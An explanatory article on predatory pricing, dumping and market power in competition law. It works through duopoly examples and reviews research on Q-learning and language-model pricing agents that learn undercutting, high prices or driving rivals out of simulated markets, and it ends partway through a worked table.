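# Predatory pricing and market power learned by pricing algorithms, and how competition law treats them

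## What do predatory pricing, dumping, market power and a learning seller mean?

Predatory pricing means giving up profit through low prices to drive out or discipline a rival, and then gaining from the weaker competition that follows. Competition law (antitrust law, in American usage) forbids it in the United States and the European Union. Competition law also deals with market power, the ability to profitably hold price above the competitive level. Market power comes in degrees, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) distinguish it from dominance, a legal status that a firm either has or lacks in a given market and that brings special duties under EU law.

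These ideas developed when managers chose prices and could explain their choices. Software now sets many prices, and some of it adjusts its pricing towards whatever has earned the most profit. A learning seller is one that sets prices using such software, or using a language model instructed to make money. It may find that undercutting its rivals is most profitable, or that keeping prices high is. Judging either outcome requires a benchmark to compare the price with.

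### Costs and the two benchmark prices

Suppose a market has two sellers (a duopoly) and each unit costs 1 to make. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $r$ sells $10 - 2p + r$ units per period, so it sells less when it raises its own price and more when its rival raises prices. Each seller also pays rent of 12 per period, however much it sells.

Marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, which is 1 here. Average variable cost is the cost that changes with output, divided by the number of units. It is also 1 here, because every unit costs the same to make. Average total cost includes the rent. A seller with six customers has an average total cost of 1 + 12/6 = 3, and one with twelve customers has an average total cost of 1 + 12/12 = 2. A price of 2.50 would cover average variable cost for both sellers, but would cover average total cost only for the seller with twelve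 customers.

In real accounts, the European Commission notes, more costs count as variable over a longer period or a larger change in output. Rent is fixed over a week but not over five years, because the seller can give up the premises in that time. Authorities therefore sometimes use two substitutes. Average avoidable cost covers what the firm would have saved by not producing the output under suspicion, including the cost of any capacity added to produce it. Long-run average incremental cost covers everything that a product adds to the firm's costs over its life, including development money already spent, but leaves out costs that the firm would bear without the product. The Commission's example is a shop that sells books and electronic devices. If it sold only books, it would still pay its managing director but would need less floor space and fewer check-out counters, so the incremental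 cost of the devices includes part of the cost of the premises but not the director's pay.

The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price for one period, given what the others charge. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. In the duopoly, a seller's profit is $(p-1)(10-2p+r)-12$, which is greatest at $p = (12+r)/4$. Both sellers satisfy that formula only when each charges 4, so 4 is the competitive price. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit. If both charge the same $p$, each sells $10-p$ units, and the most profitable common price is 5.50. Economists call any price above the competitive one supracompetitive, as in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026).

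| Situation | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the competitive price | 4.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Both at the monopoly price | 5.50 | 5.50 | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| A undercuts B | 4.50 | 5.50 | 10.75 | 3.75 |
| A cuts very deeply, B replies as best it can | 1.50 | 3.38 | −6.81 | −0.72 |
| B has left the market | 5.50 | none | 18.38 | none |

The competitive price of 4 is well above marginal cost because the two products differ and some customers stay with the more expensive one. A margin over cost is therefore not in itself a sign that competition has failed. When the products are identical, the cheaper seller takes every customer. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, explains that the sellers then undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of production. The third row of the table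 also shows why high prices tend not to last. Both sellers earn more profit at 5.50 than at 4, but either can earn even more for one period by cutting its price while the other keeps its price unchanged.

### Sacrifice and recoupment

The U.S. Supreme Court described predatory prices in *Pacific Bell Telephone Co. v. linkLine Communications, Inc.* (2009; *linkLine*) as below-cost prices that drive rivals out and let the monopolist raise its prices later and recover its losses. The last two rows of the table work through the two phases, below-cost pricing and the later price increase.

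In the sacrifice phase, A charges 1.50. B's best reply is to charge about 3.38, which still leaves it 0.72 short of its rent each period. A loses far more, 6.81 per period, because it now serves more than ten customers at a margin of only 0.50 each. A could have earned 6.00 at the competitive price, so it gives up 12.81 per period.

Recoupment, the second phase, begins once B has gone. Some of B's former customers turn to A, which then sells $15 - 1.5p$ units (found by setting B's sales to zero in the demand formulas). A's best price is 5.50 and its profit 18.38, which is 12.38 more than under competition. Before interest, A needs slightly more than one period of monopoly to recover the profit it gave up in each period of predation. The plan's success depends on what B and other firms do. If B covers its losses from savings and stays in the market, A's sacrifice grows. If a new seller enters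 as soon as the price rises to 5.50, A never gets its money back.

During the first phase an observer sees only a low price, which can have many innocent explanations. A new shop may sell cheaply for a few months to become known, or a grocer may have fruit that will spoil by Monday. Demand may also be weak. A seller that already owes its rent loses less by selling at 1.50 than by closing for the month, because each sale still brings in 0.50 towards the 12 it owes. Weak demand no longer explains a price below average variable cost, because every sale then adds to the loss and the seller would do better to sell nothing. This is why average variable cost and average total cost became the usual benchmarks in predation cases, although even a price below both may be only a new shop's introductory offer.

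A court that mistakes ordinary price cutting for predatory pricing does harm, because it punishes conduct it wants to encourage. The Court repeated in *linkLine* that cutting prices to win business is often "the very essence of competition", and a firm that fears a lawsuit may keep its prices up.

### Three senses of "dumping"

Dumping, a term often used as a synonym for predatory pricing, has a precise meaning in trade law that does not require a seller to sacrifice profit or plan to drive out rivals. Under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI*, a firm dumps a product when it exports it at less than its normal value. The full definition, quoted in the commentary *The WTO Anti-Dumping Agreement*, compares the export price with the price of the like product for consumption in the exporting country. A steelmaker that charges 100 at home and 80 abroad is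 therefore dumping, even if its steel costs only 60 to make.

Dumping also has different legal consequences from predatory pricing. UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, explains that the underlying treaty article condemns dumping that injures a domestic industry but does not prohibit it. The importing country may offset the dumping, typically with a duty equal to the gap between the export price and the normal value, according to a trade glossary from the Organization of American States (OAS). It need not show that the exporter hoped to drive rivals out or could raise its prices afterwards.

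In everyday speech, people call any cheap imports *dumped*. *Response to unfair trade practices* contrasts this loose usage with the treaty's strict criteria.

*Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues, 2024) uses "dumping" for a strategy in which a simulated firm tries to take customers from its rivals by setting its price below the market average and producing as much as it can. This definition does not consider the firm's costs. The paper also uses "market power" for a strategy of selling very little at a very high price, whereas lawyers and economists use the term for an ability that a firm may have without using it.

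None of these three kinds of dumping is an offence by that name under competition law. Governments address trade-law dumping through customs duties, and "dumped" in the everyday sense means only that something is cheap. Dumping in the simulation sense is closest to what a competition authority would investigate, but a firm that sells a great deal at slightly below the average price, and above its own costs, is simply competing. Calling it a predator would require comparing its price with its costs and asking what it stood to gain if its rivals left the market.

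### How a learning seller sets a price

The simplest learning seller repeatedly observes something about the market, sets a price, receives a profit, and updates its estimate of how good that price was. The number the software is trained to maximise is its reward, and the rule it learns for turning what it observes into a price is its policy. In the simulation by Brusatin and colleagues, a learning firm observes how far its price was from the market average and how its output compared with demand, then adjusts its price and planned output. The designers set its reward as its profit, replaced by a penalty of −100 if it goes bankrupt, and the firm learned its policy through training.

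Their firms use Q-learning, the method behind much of the research on pricing algorithms. The software keeps a table with a row for every situation $s$ it can distinguish and a column for every action $a$ it can take, such as a price. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the total profit, present and future, that will follow from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each period the software corrects one entry:

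$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new situation. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the old estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future profit counts. Brusatin and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so a profit twenty periods away counts about 36% as much as the same profit today.

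The duopoly can show the rule at work. Suppose seller A observes only B's last price. In the row for "B at 5.50", the entry for charging 4.50 stands at 150. A charges 4.50, B is still at 5.50, and A earns 10.75. B then cuts its price to 4. The best entry in the row for "B at 4" is 120, which is what a profit of 6 in every period is worth at this discount factor. The corrected entry is

$$0.9 \times 150 + 0.1 \times (10.75 + 0.95 \times 120) \approx 147.5$$

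The estimate for undercutting fell, even though A had an excellent period, because undercutting led to a worse situation. The same arithmetic can raise the estimate for a price that loses money now but leads to a market without rivals. This could not happen with $\gamma = 0$, because only the current period's profit would count. The table contains only estimates of profit, so it does not record any purpose behind a price.

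A seller that always picked the highest entry would never learn about prices it had not tried. During training it therefore sometimes picks a price at random, with a probability that its designers lower as training goes on. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites the classic 1992 guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy if it explores exhaustively. The guarantee applies to a Markov decision process, in which the same action in the same situation always leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. A rival that is also learning changes how it responds over time, so the guarantee does not cover two Q-learners in one market, and researchers need experiments to find out what the two learn to do.

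Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of choosing prices from a table of values. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each price a probability. After a run of trading, the software shifts the network's weights so that prices with better-than-expected results become more likely and the others less likely.

A language model can be a learning seller in two ways. The first is to train it on the pricing task. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) trained a small language model on a simulated duopoly by policy gradient, so that profits changed its weights. The second, simpler way is to leave the model as it is and give it a prompt that tells it to make money and lists past prices, sales and profits. The model then replies with its next price. Such a model adapts only through the text it receives. It has no reward in the technical sense,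 and it keeps what it learned in its general training, including from what people have written about business. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) compares language models with Q-learning in the same pricing game, where each seller can observe its own sales and both firms' prices.

### What the law does about high and low prices

American law treats very low prices more strictly than very high ones. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids monopolising a market, but a firm does not violate it merely by having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices, as the U.S. Supreme Court stated in *linkLine*. The firm must have gained or kept that power by improper means, such as predatory pricing. The Court's earlier judgment in *Trinko* went further, calling the charging of monopoly prices "an important element" of the free-market system (quoted in WilmerHale's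 *Antitrust Update*, 2004). One economic argument for allowing such prices is that they attract new sellers, at least where entry is easy.

Rivals that agree to charge 5.50 break the law in both the United States and Europe. But they may also arrive at 5.50 without an agreement, if each keeps its price up because it expects the other to react to a cut. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing does not cover it.

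EU law has the same two prohibitions, on exclusion by a dominant firm (Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union) and on agreements (Article 101). But Article 102 also covers exploitation, which the European Commission describes as harming consumers directly through unfair trading conditions or excessive prices. A dominant seller whose software had settled on a very high price could therefore face a case in the EU even if it had driven out no rival and made no agreement. In the United States, its pricing would generally be lawful.

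## Can a seller that learns only from its profits discover dumping and market-power pricing?

In a simulated economy studied by Brusatin and colleagues, firms that learned their prices by Q-learning, with profit as their only guide, discovered both market-power pricing and dumping without being given a description of either. When buyers compared only a couple of shops, a lone learning firm sold very little at very high prices. When buyers compared more shops, it undercut the market and produced as much as it could, which is what "dumping" means in the simulation. The simulation does not establish that this is predatory pricing, despite the resemblance, because of how its firms and buyers behave.

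### The simulated economy

The simulation extends an existing model of a whole economy, with 1,000 workers, 100 firms that make consumer goods, 20 that make machinery, and one bank. Workers spend their wages on consumer goods and deposit whatever is left. The firms' owners live on dividends. A consumer-goods firm needs workers and machines in fixed proportions, and can borrow from the bank. Any goods it has not sold by the end of a period go to waste.

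Each period, a consumer-goods firm chooses a price and a target output. In the original model, every firm sets both with a rule of thumb based on whether it sold everything and how its price compared with the market average.

| | Price below the average | Price at or above the average |
|---|---|---|
| Sold everything | Raise the price | Raise output |
| Had goods left over | Cut output | Cut the price |

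Each firm changes its price by a random amount of up to 10% and its output by a fixed share of the gap between output and demand. This rule moves its price towards the average and its output towards what it can sell. The rule also makes firms easy to undercut, because a firm with unsold goods and a below-average price reduces its output, and no firm ever cuts its price to retaliate against a particular rival.

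Brusatin and colleagues had Q-learning software run between 1 and 20 of the 100 firms. A learning firm observes the same two signals as the others, expressed as percentage gaps and rounded to a fixed set of values so that its table has a finite number of rows. It then changes its price and target output by percentages from a fixed list and, unlike its rivals, can change both at once. It is trained to maximise inflation-adjusted profit, defined as sales revenue minus wages, investment, loan instalments and dividends. It does not observe its rivals' finances or how many have failed.

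Training lasted 100 episodes. In each, all firms followed the rule of thumb for 300 periods, then the learners took over for 5,000. A learner began by choosing at random, and the chance of a random choice fell by a tenth with each episode until it reached 1%. The reported results are averages over 20 further episodes, in which each learner always picked the best entry in its table.

A learner practised for 500,000 periods in total, which would take almost 1,400 years for a shop that changed its prices once a day. A real seller could not learn these strategies this way from its own sales alone, and would need a simulator or a faster method.

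### Why the number of shops each buyer compares matters

Buyers in this economy decide how much to spend before they see any prices. Each then visits a few shops at random and buys from the cheapest. If that shop runs out, the buyer takes the rest of the budget to the next cheapest. Brusatin and colleagues varied the number of shops visited from 2 to 10 and treated that number as the level of competition in the market.

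With a single learner and two shops per buyer, the learner charged far more than its rivals and sold far less. With five shops per buyer, it kept its price slightly below its rivals' prices as they rose and fell, and sold considerably more. The change between the two strategies was abrupt, but the paper is inconsistent about where it happens, because it describes the high-price strategy as the result for "2 or 3" shops and the low-price strategy as the result for "3 or higher".

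A simplified market shows why a learner would switch. Suppose 1,000 buyers have 6 each to spend, a unit costs 1 to make, and the other 99 shops charge 2. If our seller charges just under 2, every buyer who visits it spends the whole 6 there, and about 3 of that is profit. If it charges a very high price, it gets only the buyers who found every cheaper shop on their list sold out. Suppose each cheaper shop has a 60% chance of being sold out. Those buyers still spend all 6, and nearly all of it is profit because the seller supplies so few goods in return.

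| Shops each buyer visits | Buyers who visit our seller | Profit from undercutting | Buyers with nowhere cheaper to go | Profit from a very high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 12.0 | 72 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 10.8 | 65 |
| 5 | 50 | 150 | 6.5 | 39 |
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 1.0 | 6 |

Each extra shop on a buyer's list brings the undercutter more visitors. It also gives the expensive seller's visitors another chance to find something cheaper, so the number of captive buyers falls quickly. The number of shops per buyer at which the two strategies earn the same depends on the assumptions. If cheaper shops were sold out 70% of the time, the strategies would earn almost the same with three shops per buyer (90 and 88), and small details could determine which one a learner adopts.

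The example also shows a weakness in the "market power" result. A buyer with 6 left spends 6 whether it buys three units or a tenth of one, so raising the price leaves the seller's revenue unchanged and lowers its production costs. The buyers' rule never has them refuse to buy because the price is too high. Real buyers often do, which would limit how far a learner could raise its price. The more believable part of the finding is that sellers gain from high prices when buyers compare few shops.

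Other simulations give mixed evidence on how buyers' search affects prices. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) also found that sellers run by language models undercut each other more when buyers could compare more shops. But *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that costly search can accompany low prices among Q-learning sellers that also bid for sponsored advertisements. When search cost buyers nothing, these sellers settled on an average price of 1.70, above the competitive price of about 1.47. When search was costly enough, their prices could fall below the competitive level. The effect of search therefore depends on what else the sellers are competing over.

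### What happens with several learners

Brusatin and colleagues next fixed the number of shops per buyer at five and added more learners. They first made all the learners share one Q-table, as if several shops used the same pricing software, which pooled their experience. One or two learners still undercut the market. Three or more charged about the market average and produced moderate amounts, and their profits dropped sharply. Profits kept falling, but more slowly, as the number of learners grew.

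The paper calls this third strategy "perfect competition", but notes that this stretches the technical term. In a perfectly competitive market, competition drives price down to marginal cost. Here the learners only matched an average price, which was set mostly by firms following a rule of thumb and could be well above cost.

The proposed explanation is that several profit-maximising firms compete too fiercely for undercutting to pay. This is hard to reconcile with the results when each learner had its own table. In the same market, with the same five shops per buyer, three separate learners all kept undercutting and earned much more than three learners with a shared table. The number of learners therefore cannot by itself explain why they end up at market-level prices.

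Brusatin and colleagues attribute the separate learners' success to "subtle tacit coordination", but a simpler explanation is that three undercutters rarely compete for the same buyers. When each buyer visits five of 100 shops at random, about 92% of the buyers who visit one learner visit neither of the other two. Coordination would also have been difficult because the learners could see only the market average, not one another's prices. If one firm in a hundred cuts its price by 10%, a simple average of all prices moves by just 0.1%, so a learner would struggle to notice a rival's price cut, let alone punish it.

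The shared-table result remains unexplained, and it may be partly due to the training method. A shared table combines the experience of several firms and makes them all change their behavior together. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns that reinforcement-learning algorithms are sensitive to their settings and starting points, and can settle on inferior policies without any sign of failure. Training the same learners with different learning rates and exploration schedules would show whether the switch at three comes from the market or the software.

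As the number of separate learners grew, they split into groups. With four learners, some undercut while others priced at the market level. With 15, a third group appeared that sold small amounts at very high prices, and with 20 all three groups were clearly distinct. Separate learners earned more on average than learners with a shared table.

This can happen without any learner knowing about the groups. With 20 learners, about 58% of the buyers who visit one of them also visit another, so undercutters compete with each other for many of the same customers. Some learners can then do better by pricing at the average, and others by serving buyers who find the cheap shops sold out. A learner with its own table can move into whichever niche is profitable, while learners that share a table all follow the same policy.

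### Output, bankruptcies and stability

Gross domestic product (GDP) was higher with learners than in the original model, however many there were and whether they shared a table or had separate ones. It was highest when 7, 10 or 15 learners shared a table and priced at the market level, even though an individual firm that undercuts the market produces more than one that follows it.

GDP stability depended on the learners' strategy. GDP fluctuated more than in the original model with one or two undercutting learners, and less with three or more learners on a shared table. Economies with separate learners, some of which kept undercutting, were less stable than those with shared tables, although they also became more stable as the number of learners grew.

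Brusatin and colleagues blame the instability on bankruptcies, arguing that undercutting makes the rule-following firms more likely to fail. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. In a sample run with one undercutting learner, a rule-following firm's sales sometimes drop to zero and then slowly recover, which suggests bankruptcy, while the learner's sales stay high. But firms also fail in the original model, so to attribute the bankruptcies to the learner, one would have to count failures in otherwise identical economies with and without it.

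In another test, all households suddenly became 30% more inclined to spend. Both versions of the economy with seven learners met the extra demand faster than the original model and with less inflation, and the version with a shared table did best.

### What would make it predation?

Brusatin and colleagues describe their dumping firms as cutting prices below the market level "to eliminate competition". The results do not require that aim, because a seller that is slightly cheaper than the shops around it gains customers in the same period, whether or not any rival fails.

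The paper also does not show that the learner sacrificed profit, because it compares the learner's prices only with the market average and not with its costs. The learner's high profits suggest that it covered its costs over a whole run. In the original version of the economic model, rule-following firms cannot price below their average cost, so a price slightly under the market average would probably still be profitable. But averages can hide short periods of selling at a loss. Detecting these would require recording the learner's price, average variable cost and average total cost in every period. The reward is not a substitute for this cost data, because it subtracts dividends, which are payments to owners rather than a cost of production. It also subtracts the full price of a machine in the period when the firm buys it, although the machine lasts much longer.

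A price above cost could still involve a sacrifice if the learner would have earned more by charging a higher one. One way to check would be to retrain the learner in an economy where rivals cannot go bankrupt, for example because their owners immediately cover any losses. If it chose the same prices there, it would not be cutting prices to drive rivals out. If it chose higher prices, the profit it gave up by charging less in the ordinary economy would measure the sacrifice.

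Recoupment looks even less likely. In the sample run with five shops per buyer, the learner's price stays below its rival's throughout, with no later phase of high prices. The original model also gives the learner little opportunity to recoup losses. When a firm goes bankrupt, its owner puts in new money and it starts again, so there are always 100 firms and the survivors never have the market to themselves. At most, the learner gains some customers while a failed rival rebuilds.

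The learner is also poorly suited to finding a strategy whose profits come late. With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.6% of the same profit today. And because the learner does not observe how many rivals remain, it can learn a rule such as "price low until they leave, then raise the price" only through the effect of their departure on its own demand and the average price. A fair test would let bankrupt firms leave for good, make entry costly, and show the learner how many rivals are left. Predation would then appear as a period of sacrificed profit, followed by exits and a price rise large enough to recoup it. The theory of equilibrium predation addresses whether such a plan can be profitable against rivals who foresee it.

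The rivals would have to change as well. A firm that follows a fixed rule cannot save up for a price war, or match a price cut in the expectation that the aggressor will give up, so a strategy that works against it may fail against rivals that can. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), standard learning algorithms competed with each other in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Most of them settled close to the competitive price, which in such a market is barely above cost and leaves sellers little profit.

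A badly chosen reward can lead a seller to price below cost even if it gains nothing from driving rivals out, so such a price would not by itself show that the seller had learned predation. *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an agent that priced rooms and was rewarded for revenue. It learned an "occupancy-heavy shortcut", filling rooms at the expense of its rates, and giving it a market forecast did not fix this. A penalty for undercutting helped but was brittle. A seller trained on revenue alone has no reason to avoid selling at a loss, since its reward does not include costs. Retraining it on profit would show whether the low prices came from leaving costs out.

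Two members of the original team, Andrea Coletta and Aldo Glielmo, have since worked on *JaxMARL-BC* (Montagnani, Coletta and colleagues, 2026), which simulates households that learn how much to consume and work. Its results do not test the pricing strategies, but its software completed 110 training runs in two hours, a job that would previously have taken more than a month. A pricing model rebuilt in the same way could run each of the comparisons above many times.

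## When does driving a rival out pay, and do algorithms find it?

Predatory pricing pays if the rival leaves before the predator's losses exceed its later gains, and if no new seller takes the rival's place. Many economists once thought this so unlikely that no sensible firm would try it, but theorists later identified circumstances in which it can work. In 2025, researchers in Munich reported that pricing algorithms trained only on profit had learned to drive rivals out of a simulated market without charging less than their costs.

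### The case against predation

In *Predatory Price Cutting*, McGee (1958) studied the trial record of the Standard Oil case, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1911. He found little evidence that John D. Rockefeller's company had ruined other oil refiners by cutting prices in one local market after another, as the popular account held, and thought the tactic would have made no sense.

To force the price down, a predator has to serve the customers it lures away, so it sells more at the below-cost price than any rival does. With 75% of the market and the same unit costs as its rivals, it would lose about three times as much as all of them together. The rivals could shut down for a while and reopen when the price rose. Even if they went bankrupt, someone could buy their plants and restart production. If entry were easy, the monopoly price would also attract new sellers.

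Buying the rivals would be cheaper and would bring in monopoly profits at once. Standard had in fact acquired 123 refineries.

The earlier duopoly shows how strong this argument is. A's price of 1.50 cost it 12.81 per period compared with ordinary competition, while B gave up only 6.72. At a discount factor of 0.95, B's business is worth 120 and a lasting monopoly is worth 367.5 to A. If A bought B for 120, it would be left with 247.5. A price war would be worth more than that only if B gave up within five periods. If B lasted fourteen, A would have done better to keep competing peacefully. B loses 0.72 per period during the war, so it could last that long with savings or loans of about 10. B therefore has good reason to hold out, and if A foresees this, it should not start the price war.

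Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a judge, argued that the number of theories of predation was no evidence that it existed. He compared predation to dragons, remarking that "600 years ago there were a thousand positions on what dragons looked like" (quoted in Edlin (2002), *Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing*).

McGee's argument has weak points even on its own terms. He assumed that no law prevented a firm from buying its rivals, but merger control now often stops purchases that would create a monopoly. A price war may also make rivals cheaper to buy. McGee doubted this and suggested checking the prices that alleged predators had paid. In *Predatory Pricing*, Bolton, Brodley and Riordan cite American Tobacco, which secretly controlled seemingly independent firms and had them undercut rivals until the rivals sold out at depressed prices. In *The Chicago School and the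 Irrelevance of Predation*, Giocoli (2022) notes that a 2007 re-examination of the Standard Oil record found mistakes and omissions in McGee's account.

Court records do not establish how common predation is. Roland Koller's 1969 study found attempts at predation in seven of 23 sufficiently documented cases, and success in four. A later study by Zerbe and Cooper found predatory pricing in 27 of 40 cases. Bolton and colleagues point out that both samples omit cases that settled and rivals that sold out or gave in without suing.

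### Why a rival may run out of money

In the duopoly, B survives only if someone lends it about 10. Lester Telser examined this problem in a 1966 article on the "long purse", the larger cash reserve with which a predator can outlast its rival. But a rival with a sound business should be able to borrow, and a predator that expects lenders to fund the rival has no reason to attack.

Lenders may not fund B through its losses, because they cannot easily tell what caused them. A loss of 0.72 could come from A's price cuts or from careless management at B, and B's managers will blame A either way. Lenders therefore often lend in stages and stop if early results are poor. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, showed that this protection against bad managers gives a competitor a reason to make those results poor. A more patient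 lender would discourage predation but have less control over the managers. The best contract balances these two effects, so it may still leave a competitor with an incentive to attack.

A cable television company in Sacramento, California, seems to have exploited this weakness. An entrant with $6 million had built a network running past 5,000 homes and planned to expand across a market of 400,000. The incumbent offered some customers basic service for $1 a month, and gave free colour televisions to people who had signed up with the entrant. After eight months the entrant stopped connecting new customers, and it later shut down its system, abandoning almost $5 million of investment. According to Bolton and colleagues, the incumbent spent about $1 million on its campaign and estimated that keeping the entrant out saved it $16.5 million a year.

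The entrant had to pay for its cables before it had customers, while the incumbent could limit most of its discounts to one district. This reverses the sceptics' assumption about who loses more. The case is not conclusive, because the parties settled for $12 million during the trial and no court decided whether the price cuts caused the exit.

### Fighting one rival to deter the next

A price war that loses money in one town may still pay if it frightens off entrants in others. Reinhard Selten, a game theorist, showed that this intuition fails when everyone knows the incumbent's profits. Suppose a chain store has a monopoly in 20 towns and faces a possible entrant in each, one after another, with these profits:

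| What happens in a town | Entrant's profit | Chain store's profit |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| The entrant comes in and the store shares the market | 0.5 | 0 |
| The entrant comes in and the store fights | −0.5 | −1 |

In the chain-store paradox, a chain store faces a potential entrant in each of twenty towns, one town at a time. In the last town, it has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market and the entrant comes in. The entrant in the nineteenth town knows that a fight there could not change what happens in the twentieth, so it comes in too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

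*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) added a small doubt about whether the store is "tough", meaning that it is better off fighting than sharing. In this example, entrants think there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is. With the profits above, an entrant stays out if it thinks a fight is more likely than not. Only a tough store would fight in the last town, so a 1 in 10 chance is too low to deter entry there.

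In earlier towns, an ordinary store also has a reason to fight, because sharing the market would prove that it is not tough. This makes a fight more likely than the chance of toughness alone would suggest. To deter an entrant, the chance that the store is tough needs to be 1/2 in the last town, 1/4 in the one before, then 1/8, then 1/16. The chance here is 1/10, above 1/16, so the store deters the first 17 entrants without fighting any of them.

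Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result in a different model. The predator only needs to make entry less profitable than the entrant's alternatives. It need not recover its losses in the town where it fights, or even drive that rival out. In their model, as the entrants' doubts shrink towards zero, predation becomes vanishingly rare but the threat still deters entry. A market may therefore have no price wars because the threat of one keeps entrants out.

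The early American telephone industry is a possible example. When a local company entered Madison, Wisconsin, at half the Bell company's price, Bell cut its rates to a quarter of their original level and kept them low. The entrant won far more customers than Bell but struggled to raise money for a wider network. After 13 years it sold out to Bell for much less than its shareholders had invested. Would-be entrants in Milwaukee then failed to find funding. Bolton and colleagues read this as financial predation strengthened by reputation. They would not accept reputation alone as a theory in court, because a claim that a firm wanted to look irrationally tough is easy to make and hard to prove.

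### Hiding demand and keeping a rival's costs high

A new seller often tries out a market before committing to it, and an incumbent can distort what the seller learns. Suppose B, the new seller, charges 4 and expects A, the incumbent, to do the same. B then expects to sell 6 units and earn a profit of 6. If A secretly cuts its price to 2, B sells 4 units and only breaks even. B would also sell 4 units if A had kept its price at 4 and the market were smaller, with demand of $8 - 2p + r$ instead of $10 - 2p + r$. B may therefore wrongly conclude that the market is not worth entering.

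An open price cut can also work, because B still does not learn how it would do under normal conditions. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of predation in 1986 and called it signal jamming.

It is hard to tell from the outside which strategy a firm is following. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folgers coffee to the eastern United States, the makers of Maxwell House cut prices sharply in response. Milgrom and Roberts suggest that the price wars may have kept Folgers out of New York City, which would fit a reputation strategy. Bolton and colleagues use the same episode as an example of interference with a market test.

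Low prices can also give a seller a lasting cost advantage. In many industries unit costs fall as a firm gains production experience, so each sale a firm takes from a rival lowers its own future costs and keeps the rival's high. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan showed in 1994 that this can make it profitable to price a rival out of the market. Predation is hard to identify in these industries, because a firm might charge the same low price just to gain experience.

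David Besanko, Ulrich Doraszelski and Yaroslav Kryukov (2014) tried to separate these motives by splitting the incentive to cut prices into its parts. They also found that aggressive and much milder pricing can both be equilibria in the same market. Knowing the market's costs and demand would then not be enough to predict which one a learning seller would settle on.

Fumagalli and Motta's *A Simple Theory of Predation* describes a related strategy for markets where an entrant needs a certain scale to succeed. The incumbent sells to the first buyers at a loss to keep the entrant below that scale, then charges later buyers the monopoly price.

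These theories all describe a firm that already understands its situation, so they do not show that software could find such a strategy by trial and error.

### Algorithms that learned to drive rivals out

Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, tested this in a market where, unlike in the simulation by Brusatin and colleagues, failed firms leave for good. They started from a model that Selten published in 1965, in which customers move only gradually to cheaper sellers. Each firm $i$ has a demand level $D$, which is the price at which it would sell nothing. At a price $p$ it sells $D - p$ units, and with a unit cost of $c$ it earns $(p-c)(D-p)$. Its demand in the next period depends on how its price compares with the average price $\bar p$:

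$$D_{t+1}^i = D_t^i + \bar p_t - p_t^i$$

A firm that charges 0.10 less than the average gains 0.10 in demand, and the other firms together lose the same amount. A firm must leave permanently once its demand falls below its unit cost, because nobody would then buy from it at a price that covered that cost. The remaining firms divide its customers. No firm may charge less than its own unit cost.

The experiments ran for four periods with three firms, each starting with a demand of 1. Two firms had a unit cost of 0.8, and Pieroth and colleagues varied the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95 in 60 steps. Each firm had its own neural network, trained by one of two policy-gradient methods to maximise total profit over the four periods. In some runs the firms could see everyone's demand, while in others they knew only which period it was, so a policy was a list of four prices. Five repetitions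 of each combination gave 1,200 training runs.

The three networks learned by playing against each other (self-play). Self-play need not end in an equilibrium, so the researchers checked by holding two firms' policies fixed and searching for a more profitable policy for the third. No firm could gain more than 0.032 by switching. For the firm whose cost varied, the gain was at most about 5% of what it could have earned when its cost was below 0.685.

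The check is less reassuring for the other two firms. They could have gained at most 0.010 by changing policy, but in the worst cases the gain was almost half of what they could have earned. Pieroth and colleagues attribute the high percentage to these firms' tiny profits. Even so, a weak firm might have earned noticeably more, relative to its own profit, with another policy.

The outcome depended on the third firm's cost. From the lowest costs to the highest, there were four regimes:

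| Regime | What happened |
|---|---|
| Dominance | The third firm had a large cost advantage and drove out both rivals. |
| Predation | It drove out one rival and shared the market with the other. |
| Competition | Costs were similar enough for all three to stay. |
| Marginalisation | The third firm had a large cost disadvantage, and its rivals drove it out. |

At a cost of 0.51, for example, the third firm started by pricing close to its cost and had pushed one rival out by the third period. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. The same four regimes appeared whether or not the firms could see each other's demand.

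### Two rounds by hand

The prices in this example are illustrative, not the ones the algorithms learned. Suppose the low-cost firm has a unit cost of 0.51 and charges 0.55, while both rivals charge 0.87. The average price is about 0.76, so the low-cost firm's demand rises from 1 to 1.21 and each rival's falls to 0.89. If all three firms repeat these prices, each rival's demand falls to 0.79, below its cost of 0.8, and both rivals have to leave.

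| Period | Cheap firm's demand | Its price | Its profit | Each rival's demand | Each rival's profit |
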